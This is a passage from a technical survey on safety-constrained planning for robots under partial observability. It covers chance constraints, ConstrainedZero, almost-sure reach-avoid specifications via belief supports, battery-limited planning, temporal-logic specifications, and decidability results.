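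With a limit of 0.095, the ceiling is 0.53 and the same crossing passes the test. Yet a policy that crosses after both readings has a total risk of 0.1, which exceeds the limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman stress that the test can only rule out branches, so the planner still has to check the remaining policies. They also describe RAO\* as applying the limit from every belief at which the robot still has to act, which would directly rule out crossing after a "drop" reading.

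Because the risk estimate is optimistic, a search that stops early may return a policy whose unexplored branches are more dangerous than estimated. RAO\* also has to expand every possible observation, which works only if there are finitely many and preferably few. It considers only deterministic policies, as *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) notes. The inventors of RAO\* tested it on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents. Huang, Jasour and colleagues (2018) extended it to a vehicle driving among others that it does not control, in *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner prepares a library of manoeuvres beforehand so the vehicle can look up safe sequences while driving.

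A robot that sees its state can sometimes use a much simpler method. The chance of surviving a fixed path is the product of the chances of surviving its steps, and taking negative logarithms turns that product into a sum. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) uses this sum so that an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can handle risk. A limit of 0.1 on the probability of failure becomes a budget of 0.105, and a step with a 1% risk uses 0.01005 of it, so the path can include up to ten such steps. Under partial observability, the robot's route depends on what it observes, so there is no single path whose steps can be summed.

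### Limits on the belief itself

Zhitnikov and Indelman propose checking the robot's future beliefs instead of its future runs. A belief passes if it gives the robot a probability of at least δ of being in a safe state. With probability at least 1 − ε, every belief along the way must pass. In their example, three equally likely observations leave the robot safe with probabilities 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so an ordinary chance constraint that requires 70% safety accepts the action. The new constraint, with δ = 0.7 and ε = 0, rejects it because the first observation gives a probability of only 0.1.

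The planner can estimate the probability of failure by sampling sequences of observations and counting how many pass. With 100 sequences and a limit of ε = 0.05, it can accept a policy as soon as 95 have passed and reject it as soon as six have failed. Unlike the test in RAO\*, this count needs no further check to determine whether the policy meets the limit on the sampled sequences.

Whether the belief-level constraint is an improvement depends on when the observation arrives. A "drop" reading arrives before the robot crosses, so it makes sense to require the robot to act on it. But an observation after the crossing may only report a fall that has already happened. If the robot always detects a fall, any crossing with a nonzero risk could lead to a belief that assigns probability 1 to failure, so with ε = 0 the constraint forbids every such crossing. It might allow the same crossing for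 a robot that was worse at detecting falls. With ε = 0.02, the constraint on a robot that always detects a fall reduces to an ordinary chance constraint with a limit of 2%.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's later planner builds the version with ε = 0 into a tree search. When the search reaches a belief that fails the test, it deletes the action that led there and subtracts that action's simulated runs from the averages higher in the tree. The tree therefore contains only actions that have passed so far, and the planner can stop at any time. The planner also tests the belief after each action but before the observation. That belief averages over every possible observation, including those the search has not sampled.

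They compared the pruning planner with one that adjusts a penalty for unsafe outcomes during the search. In a task where the robot must find out where it is while avoiding a cliff and a pit, both planners had only 15 simulated runs for each decision. The penalty-based planner crashed in 16 of 70 trials and the pruning planner in none, but the pruning planner's average reward was lower (−115 against −76). In a second task, a robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit without entering a forbidden area. Neither planner entered the area in 70 trials, but the penalty-based one drove as far from it as it could and never reached the exit. Its averages included the dangerous actions it had tried during the search, so it rated even safe positions near the area poorly.

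The extra test before the observation substantially reduced collisions in a task where the robot must push a puck to a goal without touching the edges. With δ = 0.7, 70% of 20 trials were collision-free when the test was used, compared with 30% when it was not. With δ = 1, every trial was safe but the puck never reached the goal.

However, limiting the risk at each belief does not limit the risk over a whole run. With δ = 0.8, each belief can have up to a 20% chance of being unsafe, and over 20 steps those chances can add up. At this setting, a robot that had to map an obstacle while locating itself crashed in 18 of 50 trials.

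### ConstrainedZero

Estimating execution risk by simulating every run to its end is slow, especially if each simulated step needs a belief update. ConstrainedZero replaces most of that simulation with a neural network. It extends BetaZero, a planner that combines tree search with learned estimates, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does.

The network takes the mean and standard deviation of the belief and outputs a preference among actions, the expected return, and the probability of failure from that belief onwards. Training alternates between two stages. First, the planner runs many simulated episodes and records the belief at each step, the search's choice, the return that followed, and whether the episode failed from then on. Then it retrains the network on those records and uses it to guide the next batch of episodes.

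During execution, the planner searches a tree of beliefs. For each action a at each belief b it keeps two averages, Q(b, a) for the return and F(b, a) for the probability of failure. One pass of the search goes as follows:

1. Among the actions whose F is within the current threshold, choose the one with the highest return plus a bonus. The bonus favours actions that the network prefers and the search has seldom tried.
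2. Simulate the action to obtain a next belief, a reward and the immediate probability of failure p.
3. At a new belief, use the network's estimates of return and failure instead of simulating the rest of the run.
4. Carry the results back up the tree. If p′ is the estimated probability of failing later, the combined risk is p + δ(1 − p)p′, where δ is now a discount on future risk.
5. Adjust the threshold at that belief.

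The threshold Δ(b) starts at the target Δ₀. Each time the search updates an action's risk, the threshold changes by a rule from adaptive conformal prediction:

if F(b, a) > Δ(b), add η(1 − Δ₀); otherwise subtract ηΔ₀

where η is a step size. The planner then keeps Δ(b) between the lowest and highest risks among the actions it has tried from that belief. When choosing an action, it uses Δ(b) or Δ₀, whichever is larger.

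### Results on three problems

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In the first, LightDark, a robot has to work out its position and stop at the goal, and stopping anywhere else is a failure. In the second, an aircraft must avoid another, and it fails if their altitudes are within 50 metres when they meet. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground, and any leak is a failure. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed, followed by the average return.

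| Problem (target) | ConstrainedZero | With a fixed threshold | Without the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark (0.01) | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.01; 1.86 |
| Aircraft (0.01) | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.32; 0.00 |
| Carbon storage (0.05) | 0.05; 2.62 | 0.69; 6.18 | 1.00; 6.87 |

The version with a fixed threshold failed far more often, even though it sounds stricter. This is probably in part because the planner's formula scores every action zero when all of them are over the limit, so the limit no longer helps it choose. The simple cost-limited version of POMCP had similar trouble in RockSample. Much of the good performance also comes from the training beforehand. Without search, the network's action preferences gave failure rates of 0.01, 0.00 and 0.06 and only slightly lower returns.

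Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, which uses the same network and search settings but discourages failure with a penalty. On LightDark, where reaching the goal is worth 100, they varied the penalty from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero met its 1% target for failure probability and had a higher return than BetaZero's best trade-offs at that level of risk. Some penalties also worked well, but finding them took a series of training runs.

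With 100 runs, a failure rate of 1% means one failure, and the true rate could plausibly be nearly 5%. Even zero failures in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The tests show that the planner gets close to its target, but confirming a limit of 1% would take many more runs.

### How far the target is a guarantee

ConstrainedZero does not force the probability of failure below the target Δ₀. With a target of 0.01, a single action above the risk threshold raises the threshold enough to cancel 99 updates from actions below it. The threshold also can't fall below the lowest estimated risk, so at least one action is always allowed. If the safest action has an estimated risk of 0.2, the planner accepts that risk, and the 1% target no longer acts as a limit. This is sensible for a robot already in trouble, because it has to do something.

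The threshold can be too high even when a safe action exists. If the first action the search tries from a belief has an estimated risk of 0.5, the lowest and highest risks are both 0.5, and so is the threshold. While the threshold slowly falls, an action with a risk of 0.3 is acceptable, even if turning back would carry no risk.

The theory behind the adaptive rule concerns the long-run share of updates during a search in which the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. That share differs from how often the robot fails, so the theory does not limit the probability of failure. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the achieved safety may deviate from the target when the planner relies on approximations, and add that a fixed threshold would not guarantee the target either.

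The formula for combining risks, p + (1 − p)p′, is another weak point. It would be exact if p′ were the probability of failing later given that the robot survives now, as in the rule for execution risk. Moss and colleagues instead derive it by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent, which is often false when states are hidden. For example, the robot might have to go through the doorway and come back, with a 10% chance of a drop and no readings. If there is a drop, it falls the first time, and otherwise both crossings are safe, so the true risk is 10%. With 0.1 for both p and p′, the formula gives 19%.

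That error is on the cautious side. The formula can also understate the risk, but by less. If failing now rules out failing later, two failure probabilities of 0.1 add up to 0.2, and the formula gives 0.19. The discount is more worrying, because any value below 1 makes later failures count for less. At 0.95, a failure ten levels down the tree counts for only about 60% of its probability.

The learned estimate also has errors. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that the network is trained beforehand in simulation, so its error is unknown when real data differ from the simulated data. F also averages over the actions that the search tried further down the tree, and the robot may not take those actions.

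### Failures that differ in severity

A chance constraint needs a yes-or-no definition of failure. If scraping a door frame and falling down a stairwell both count, the planner treats them as equally bad. Some newer risk-averse planners therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst outcomes. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* applies CVaR to the cost of each action. Because this changes only the cost calculation, the method works with any existing planner that maximises expected reward.

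*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) at each future time step and adapts three existing online planners to use it. A parameter α sets how cautious the robot is. At α = 1 the planner maximises the ordinary expected return, and lower values give more weight to bad outcomes. In the paper's tests, the adapted planners had less severe bad outcomes than the originals.

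*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) suggests that CVaR and chance constraints suit different problems. CVaR is the natural choice for a trader who wants to limit the size of losses, while a chance constraint is better suited to keeping a robot out of dangerous places. CVaR's parameter α does not give the probability that a robot will fall, so a requirement of at most one fall in a thousand runs still calls for an explicit limit on that probability.

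## Safety with probability one

The strictest chance constraint allows no risk of failure at all. A robot can often meet it by refusing to move, so researchers usually add a goal. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, define an almost-sure reach-avoid specification by a set of unsafe states, AVOID, and a set of goal states, REACH. A policy satisfies it from a given belief if

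Pr(ever entering AVOID) = 0 and Pr(eventually entering REACH) = 1

The first condition requires that no possible run leads to an unsafe state. A robot that enters an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of events that the model allows has positive probability, so even one such run would make the probability of entering an unsafe state greater than zero. The second condition is looser because it allows runs that fail, as long as their total probability is zero. For example, if a robot's wheels slip on half of its attempts to climb a ramp, the chance that it is still at the bottom after n attempts is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The robot therefore gets up the ramp with probability one, even though the model allows a run in which it slips for ever.

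### Why only the support matters

Suppose a policy wins from a belief b, meaning that it satisfies both conditions. Its probability of failure is an average over the states the robot might be in:

Pr(failure from b) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(failure from s)

Every state in the support has b(s) > 0, so the sum is zero only if the probability of failure is zero from each of them. Similarly, the probability of reaching the goal averages to one only if it is one from each state. The policy therefore wins from every state in the support, and it still wins if the weights change. For this guarantee, a belief that gives a drop a probability of one in a million is no better than one that gives it a probability of a half. By the same argument, any smaller support inside a winning support is also winning.

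The exact transition and observation probabilities also do not matter, as long as the same ones are zero. Junges and colleagues note that the robot needs to remember only its current support, so a finite model leaves finitely many situations to consider. Suppose that no unsafe state is reachable and that, from every reachable situation, the robot reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least p. The probability that it has not reached the goal after kn steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero for any positive p. Smaller positive probabilities make the robot take longer but do not change the limit.

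The robot can also update its support without knowing any probabilities. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, give the rule, which in the notation used so far is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and Z(s′, a, o) > 0 }

The new support B′ contains every state that action a could have reached from the old support B and that could have produced the observation o. The designer needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. If the model omits a possible transition, the robot may enter an unsafe state. If it includes an impossible one, the robot may avoid harmless actions or rely on a route to the goal that does not exist.

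### A winning region by hand

The belief-support model is a fully observable MDP with one state for each support. Each action from a support has one possible successor support for each observation that could follow. A support is unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and it counts as a goal only if all its states are goals.

Take a corridor with stairs at both ends and a charging dock in the middle:

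stairs – 1 – 2 – dock – 3 – 4 – stairs

The robot steps left or right, always moves exactly one square, and senses only whether it is at the dock. The four numbered squares give 15 possible supports. To find the winning region, start with all of them and remove the losing ones:

1. From square 1, a step left leads down the stairs, and from square 4 a step right does. A robot that could be in either has no safe move, so remove the four supports that contain both 1 and 4.
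2. Look for supports where every safe move could lead to one of those four. There are none, so the robot can stay safe for ever from any of the other 11.
3. Look for supports from which the robot can never get to the dock. From {1, 3} the only safe move is right, which leads to {2, 4}. From there the only safe move is left, which leads back to {1, 3}. Remove both.
4. From {1, 2, 3} the only safe move is right, and unless the robot finds itself at the dock, its support is now {2, 4}. Remove {1, 2, 3} and, by symmetry, {2, 3, 4}.

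Nothing else changes, so the winning region consists of the dock and seven supports: the four single squares, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. From {2, 3}, for example, the robot steps right. If it is not at the dock after that step, it must be in square 4, and two steps left will take it to the dock.

Junges and colleagues call the set that remains after step 2 deadlock-free, because the robot never has to leave it. This is enough for a specification that requires only safety. But a robot that starts in {1, 3} could move back and forth forever without reaching the goal, so a region for a reach-avoid specification must also be productive, meaning that the robot can always still reach the goal without leaving the region.

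The goal must be reachable from every state in a belief support. For example, a robot may be at one of two identical-looking doors, one that sticks and opens on half of all pushes and one that is locked. After a failed push, the support still contains both doors and the next push might succeed, so the belief-support model has a path to the goal. But a robot at the locked door will push forever. Junges and colleagues define a productive region in terms of whole supports, which would accept this case, but the formula they solve requires a path from each state.

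In the corridor, even a rare wheel slip changes the region. If a slip can leave the robot where it was, {2, 3} becomes losing as well. After a step right that does not reach the dock, the robot could be in 2, 3 or 4, and neither direction is then safe for long. It can win only if it already knows which half of the corridor it is in. The region is the same whether the wheels slip once in a million steps or on every other step.

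### No deadline

A productive region keeps the goal within reach, but a policy can stay in the region without ever reaching the goal. From square 2, the robot may step right to the dock or left to square 1, so it could alternate between squares 1 and 2 forever. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) shows that a robot reaches the goal with probability one if it picks among the allowed actions at random with equal probability. An action is allowed if every support that could follow it is winning.

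Reaching the goal may take a very long time, however, and sometimes no winning policy is quick. In an example from the same paper, a robot leaves its base and enters one of several loops at random. There are three loops, of 2, 3 and 5 positions, and the robot can leave safely only from the last position of the loop it is in. All the positions look alike, so it has to wait until it would be in the last position whichever loop it had entered, which first happens at the thirtieth position. Each move, including the final attempt to leave, sends it back to base with probability 1/2, so it succeeds about once in a billion trips. Adding a fourth loop of 7 positions raises the wait to 210 positions and the average number of trips to more than 10⁶³, although the robot still reaches its goal with probability one.

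### Larger problems

If a robot cannot tell n states apart, they form 2ⁿ − 1 supports. Four squares give 15, and 40 would give about a trillion. Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability below one. For probability one, they avoid listing the supports by looking only for policies with a small, fixed amount of memory. That problem is NP-complete, so they can translate it into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy it.

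Some of the variables record which actions the policy may take in each memory state and how its memory changes. Others record which combinations of state and memory the robot can reach, and which of those have a path of at most k steps to the goal. The formula requires such a path from every reachable combination. Unsafe states have no path out, so this requirement also keeps the policy away from them.

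They tested this on a robot that crosses a grid with traps and senses only the walls around it. An earlier method that builds the belief-support model took 129 seconds on a problem with 3,573 states and reached the 30-minute time limit on one with 4,189. The SAT solver took 0.9 seconds on the 4,189-state problem and about 19 minutes on one with 39,273 states. Two memory states were enough here, but a problem in which the robot has to evade a moving agent forever needed five, and the solver proved that four were not enough. The advantage was smaller on a version of RockSample with 25,173 states, where the SAT solver took 79 seconds and the earlier method took 197.

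This method returns one policy for one starting point, and the designer has to guess the amount of memory and the path length k. Junges and colleagues build up a whole region instead:

1. Ask the solver for a policy without memory that wins from some support, and add the supports it wins from to the region.
2. Treat those supports as shortcuts. A robot that reaches one can switch to the policy already found for it.
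3. Ask for a policy, now with shortcuts, that wins from a support outside the region. Repeat until the solver finds none.

One example is a maze with three corridors that look identical. In the middle corridor, the robot must go south to reach the goal, but in the outer two, going south is unsafe and the robot must go north. No policy without memory can do both. The first round finds a policy that wins from the top corners of the maze. In a later round, a robot in one of the outer corridors only has to go north to a corner and switch to that policy.

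The method also needs no limit on path length. The solver gives each state a number, and every state must either have a possible successor with a lower number or lead to a shortcut. The table shows some of the results, with times in seconds.

| Problem | States | Observations | Supports | Policy for the start | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rocks | 816 | 74 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 | 753 |
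| Refuelling on the way | 302 | 35 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 3 |
| Evading a faster agent | 8,108 | 4,172 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 | 613 |
| Avoiding patrols | 13,021 | 8,584 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 | 745 |
| Static obstacles | 65 | 4 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 | 30 |

The number of supports depends heavily on how well the robot can tell states apart. The obstacle problem has only 65 states but as many supports as the patrol problem, because the robot senses little more than whether it is in a trap or at the exit. A standard model checker run directly on the belief-support model finished only 3 of the 12 problems within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. Unlike the SAT-based method, it guarantees the largest possible region, though Junges and colleagues report that both methods found the same regions on their benchmarks.

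Carr and colleagues split the problem into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a region for each. Each part includes the states just across its border, so that a robot leaving one quadrant does not enter a losing position in the next. They report handling problems about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

### Back to the doorway

Suppose the robot at the doorway must, with probability one, get through and never fall. Its noisy "clear" readings never remove the drop from the support of its belief, so crossing is still forbidden after 200 of them, even though the probability of a drop is then about 10⁻¹⁹² if the errors are independent. Under a chance constraint of 0.01 for the whole run, a single "clear" reading was enough to permit crossing. Here the robot can only keep looking, which is safe but doesn't get it through, or turn back. If returning to base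 also counts as reaching the goal, the robot has a winning policy, but that policy never uses the doorway.

Adding a sensor that is exact in just one direction changes this. Suppose the sensor never reads "clear" when there is a drop, but still raises a false alarm 10% of the time. A single "clear" reading then leaves only safe states in the support, so the robot may cross. After a "drop" reading, it can look again or return to base. If only the far side counts as the goal, no policy can satisfy the specification with probability one, because the robot cannot safely cross a doorway with a drop behind it.

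The benchmarks rely on this kind of certainty. In the rock-collecting problem, the robot can find out for certain whether a rock is dangerous by sampling it from an adjacent square. In Chatterjee and colleagues' version, the rover learns a rock's type when it visits the site. A real sensor's probability of error is rarely zero, so in practice someone decides which errors are unlikely enough to leave out of the model, and the guarantee does not cover those errors.

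### Battery limits

A robot that must never run out of power is a harder case. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, study a robot whose actions each use a whole number of units of charge and whose battery refills only at charging stations. It must reach a goal with probability one, never run out of charge, and minimise its expected cost. They assume the robot can read its battery level and recognise a charging station.

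Ajdarów and colleagues compute a threshold for each support and action, the lowest charge at which the robot can take that action and still be sure of reaching the goal. This avoids making the battery level part of the state, which would multiply the number of states by the battery's capacity. Battery readings also help locate the robot. If an action uses three units of charge in one state and five in another, the new reading rules out one of the two states.

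Ajdarów and colleagues show with a small example that building a model from the supports and applying an existing battery algorithm for robots that see their state can give the wrong thresholds. A robot is in one of two places that look the same but call for different actions. The right action leads to a charging station from which the robot can reach the goal, and the wrong one leads to an identical-looking station where it is stuck for good. The robot has to guess which action to take, so no policy is sure to succeed.

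As with the locked door, a model that tracks only supports misses the problem. Ajdarów and colleagues therefore add a token that marks one state in the support as the robot's guess about where it is. But the existing algorithm treats the token as visible to the robot, so it picks the right action every time and incorrectly computes that the robot can win.

To fix this, the algorithm checks every support in which the robot is at a charging station. If the support contains any state from which the robot has no chance of reaching the goal without running out of charge, it is a trap, and the algorithm stops counting it as a place to recharge. It then recomputes the thresholds and repeats the check until it finds no more traps. From any charging station that remains, the robot can guess its state and follow a plan for that state. A right guess gives it some chance of reaching the goal, and after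 a wrong one it still has enough charge to get to another usable station and guess again, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability one. A robot with no battery limit could make a new guess anywhere, but this one needs to recharge first.

Computing the thresholds took 494 seconds for an underwater vehicle on a grid of 400 cells with a noisy position sensor. It took only 65 seconds for an electric car in Manhattan, a model with 22,434 states, because the car's current junction is always known and only the traffic is uncertain. Ajdarów and colleagues then ran POMCP, restricting it to actions for which the robot had enough charge. The underwater vehicle never ran out of power and reached its goal in 87 of 100 runs, whereas with ordinary POMCP it ran out of power in 94 of 100.

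In Manhattan, ordinary POMCP ran out of power in only one run in 100 and reached the goal within the time limit in 56 runs, compared with 50 for the restricted version. It took a fast route with a small risk of running out of power, which the probability-one requirement rules out. The thresholds ensure that the car can still reach its goal, but not that it will arrive within the time limit.

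## Temporal-logic specifications and what can be decided about them

A reach-avoid specification describes a task with one goal and nothing to do afterwards. It cannot require a rover to sample a rock before it leaves, or a patrol robot to keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, can express both requirements.

The designer first chooses some basic statements, such as "trap" or "charger", and labels each state with the statements that are true in it. A formula combines these statements using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators about time. The two basic ones are "next" (○), which refers to the following step, and "until" (U), as in "stay out of the corridor until the door is open". Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, define two more from these. "Eventually p" (◇p) means "true until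 p", and "always p" (□p) means that "not p" never happens. Four short formulas cover most robot tasks:

- □¬trap. The robot never enters a trap. This is a safety requirement.
- ◇(good rock ∧ ◇exit). The robot samples a good rock and later reaches the exit. This is a reachability requirement, with two stages.
- □◇charger. At every moment, another visit to the charger still lies ahead, so the robot visits it infinitely often. This is recurrence.
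- ◇□dock. From some moment on, the robot stays at the dock for good. This is persistence.

A single step into a trap violates the first formula, but no finite run can prove that the robot will always satisfy it. A finite run can satisfy the second formula, but cannot rule it out while the robot can still reach a good rock and the exit. For recurrence and persistence, a finite run can neither prove nor rule out satisfaction, because a robot that has charged a thousand times may never charge again, and one that has stayed away for a year may come back.

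Many planners use a version of LTL for finite runs. As Zhou and colleagues note, this reduces every formula to reaching a certain set of states once. But it also changes what some formulas mean. Because no steps follow the last one, □◇charger and ◇□charger both require only that the run end at a charger. A designer who wants a robot to keep charging needs LTL over infinite runs.

### From a formula to a product POMDP

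To plan for a formula, the planner has to track how much of it the robot has completed. It does this with an automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them according to the labels of the robot's current state. The automaton for "sample a good rock and then exit" needs three states: searching, carrying and done. It moves from searching to carrying when the robot samples a good rock, and from carrying to done when the robot reaches the exit. Adding □¬trap requires a fourth state, failed, which the automaton never leaves.

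The product POMDP pairs each state of the world with a state of the automaton. Suppose a rover drives along three squares, start, rock and exit, and samples the rock by driving onto its square. The rock is good with probability 1/2. There are six world states (three squares and two kinds of rock) and three automaton states, which makes 18 pairs, but the rover can reach only six of them:

good rock: (start, searching) → (rock, carrying) → (exit, done)

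bad rock: (start, searching) → (rock, searching) → (exit, searching)

The rover satisfies the formula if it reaches a pair containing "done", so the two-stage task has become ordinary reachability.

The automaton follows the true labels, which the robot may not observe. If the rover cannot tell good rocks from bad ones, its belief after the second square is split evenly between carrying and searching, and it reaches the exit without knowing whether it has completed its task. If sampling reveals the type of rock, the rover can tell whether it has. In general, the robot can tell which state the automaton is in whenever its observations determine the labels, as they do for a charger that it always recognises. Sometimes it can tell even when they don't. For example, if exactly one of two rocks is good, a rover that drives over both must be carrying a good sample, though it never learns which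 rock the sample came from.

An automaton for a formula about infinite runs also needs a rule for which runs it accepts. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. For □◇charger, it needs only two states, "at the charger" and "away", with the first accepting. *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020) uses deterministic Rabin automata, which have pairs of state sets called Avoid and Repeat. Such an automaton accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits Avoid only finitely often and Repeat infinitely often. For ◇□dock, Avoid contains "away" and Repeat contains "docked". In the worst case, the size of these automata is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though large and useful parts of LTL translate in polynomial time.

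Zhou and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may jump once from a first part to a second. For ◇□dock, it waits in the first part, jumps at some moment, and from then on fails if the robot leaves the dock. Planners commonly treat the jump as an extra action, which can cause problems when states are hidden. Suppose a door out of the robot's sight will end up either open for ever or shut for ever, with equal probability, and the formula accepts both outcomes, so it holds with probability one. If the automaton has one jump for "open for ever" and another for "shut for ever", a planner that has to pick one will still be wrong half the time. A deterministic Rabin automaton avoids this problem because it has no jumps to choose between.

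### Formulas about beliefs

The formulas so far are about the true state. A designer may instead want the robot to be 95% sure that an aisle is clear before entering it, which is a requirement on its belief. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) uses a logic called iLTL for such requirements. Each basic statement is defined by a function f of the belief b and is true when f(b) > 0. For the aisle, f(b) = b(clear) − 0.95. Part of the paper's own example requires the probability of being in an unsafe region to stay below 0.1 from some moment on. The robot computes its belief itself, so it can always track the state of the automaton for such a formula.

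Suppose a person is in the aisle with probability 0.1, and the robot's sensor is right 90% of the time, as at the doorway. One "clear" reading makes the robot 98.8% sure that the aisle is empty. A robot that enters after such a reading and otherwise stays out satisfies the belief formula in every run, but in 1% of runs it enters an occupied aisle, which breaks the state formula "never enter an occupied aisle". A robot that enters without looking is only 90% sure that the aisle is empty, so it breaks the belief formula in every run, but it satisfies the state formula in 90% of runs.

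The gap widens over time. If the first robot enters 100 separate aisles, each after one "clear" reading, it satisfies the belief formula throughout, but the probability that it never meets anyone is only about 29%. Belief formulas suit rules that the robot has to check itself when it acts. They depend entirely on the belief being right, so a robot with a badly wrong sensor model can satisfy one while walking into people. If the designer cares about what actually happens, the formula should be about states, and the planner should compute the probability of satisfying it.

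### Which questions have an algorithm

A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer, however long that takes. For each kind of requirement, a designer might ask whether some policy satisfies it almost surely, whether some policy satisfies it with positive probability, or what the approximate maximum probability of satisfying it is. All three questions are decidable when the robot sees its state. For when it does not, *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) shows which are decidable for recurrence, persistence and the full logic. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about the maximum probability for safety and reachability.

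| Requirement | Almost surely? | With positive probability? | Approximate maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | decidable | decidable | computable |
| Reachability | decidable | decidable | not computable |
| Recurrence | decidable | undecidable | not computable |
| Persistence | undecidable | decidable | not computable |
| All of LTL | undecidable | undecidable | not computable |

The rows for recurrence and persistence differ because the two specifications require different information about the belief. To satisfy recurrence with probability one, the robot needs only to keep getting a fixed chance of success, however small, so the belief supports contain enough information, as they did for reach-avoid specifications. To satisfy persistence with probability one, the robot may have to make its chance of a further failure shrink from one attempt to the next, fast enough that the failures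 eventually stop. Whether it can do this depends on the sizes of the probabilities, which the supports leave out.

The situation is reversed when the specification only has to hold with positive probability. For persistence, the robot can guess that it is in a particular state and follow a policy that is certainly safe from there, because the guess only needs some chance of being right. For recurrence, the robot may have to make infinitely many attempts while keeping its total chance of ever getting stuck below one, and whether it can do so again depends on the exact probabilities.

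The last column is the most discouraging for engineers, who would usually accept a rough figure. Fijalkow and colleagues recall that no algorithm can even distinguish problems where the best chance of reaching the goal is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3. A deadline removes this obstacle, because a finite number of steps leaves only finitely many plans to compare. As the deadline gets later, the best chance of arriving in time rises towards the true maximum, but no general method can determine how late the deadline must be to get close.

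Safety is easier because it can be bounded from both sides. As n grows, the best chance of surviving n steps falls towards the best chance of surviving for ever, which gives an upper bound. A robot that survives for ever also becomes nearly certain that it is somewhere it can stay safe with probability one. The supports identify those places, which gives a lower bound. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) instead turns safety into a discounted reward. As the discount factor approaches 1, maximising that reward becomes equivalent to maximising the probability of staying safe.

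Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the undecidability of the first two questions depends on policies with unlimited memory, which no real robot has. Restricting policies to finite-state controllers, which have a fixed, finite amount of memory, makes both questions decidable for all of LTL in exponential time. Their memory bound for persistence is still enormous, at 2⁶ⁿ memory states for a POMDP with n states, or about 10¹⁸ for ten states. They also give a persistence problem that a finite-state controller can win but no policy based on supports can, so remembering the support is no longer enough. The maximum probability still cannot be computed, even with finite memory.

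### Why lost information defeats every algorithm

If a robot has no sensors, its plan is just a list of actions, and its belief is a set of probabilities that each action changes. Nothing resets these probabilities, so they can encode a count of any size. For example, if each push closes a hidden latch with probability 1/2, the latch is still open after n pushes with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the belief encodes the number of pushes.

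No algorithm can decide in general whether a robot in a POMDP can reach its goal with probability above a fixed threshold, even when the POMDP has only one observation. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows this by converting any machine with two counters into such a POMDP. If the machine stops, the robot can repeat a suitable list of actions until its chance of reaching the goal exceeds the threshold, but if the machine never stops, no list of actions is enough, however long. An algorithm that solved the robot's problem could therefore decide whether any two-counter machine stops. These machines can carry out any computation, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether a computation stops.

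Rounding the belief does not help, because a difference lost to rounding may decide the outcome a million steps later. The problem arises because uncertainty can build up without limit. A reliable sensor would prevent this, since an observation would eventually reveal the robot's location and make the earlier belief irrelevant.

Fijalkow and colleagues identify a class of problems, which they call posterior-deterministic, for which the maximum probability of reaching the goal can still be approximated to any desired accuracy. In these problems, once the robot knows its state, it can always work out the next one from its action and observation. The doorway problem belongs to this class because the drop never comes or goes, and crossing has only one possible outcome in each case. The tiger problem also belongs if the game ends when the agent opens a door, but a problem in which the robot's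 wheels sometimes slip without its noticing does not. Their algorithm takes triply exponential time, so for now it mainly shows that the approximation is possible.

### How belief supports can mislead

The belief-support model worked for almost-sure reach-avoid problems as long as the planner checked that every state in a support had a path to the goal. Extending the model to the rest of LTL by labelling each support as good or bad and solving the resulting MDP can fail, as *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) shows with a two-state example.

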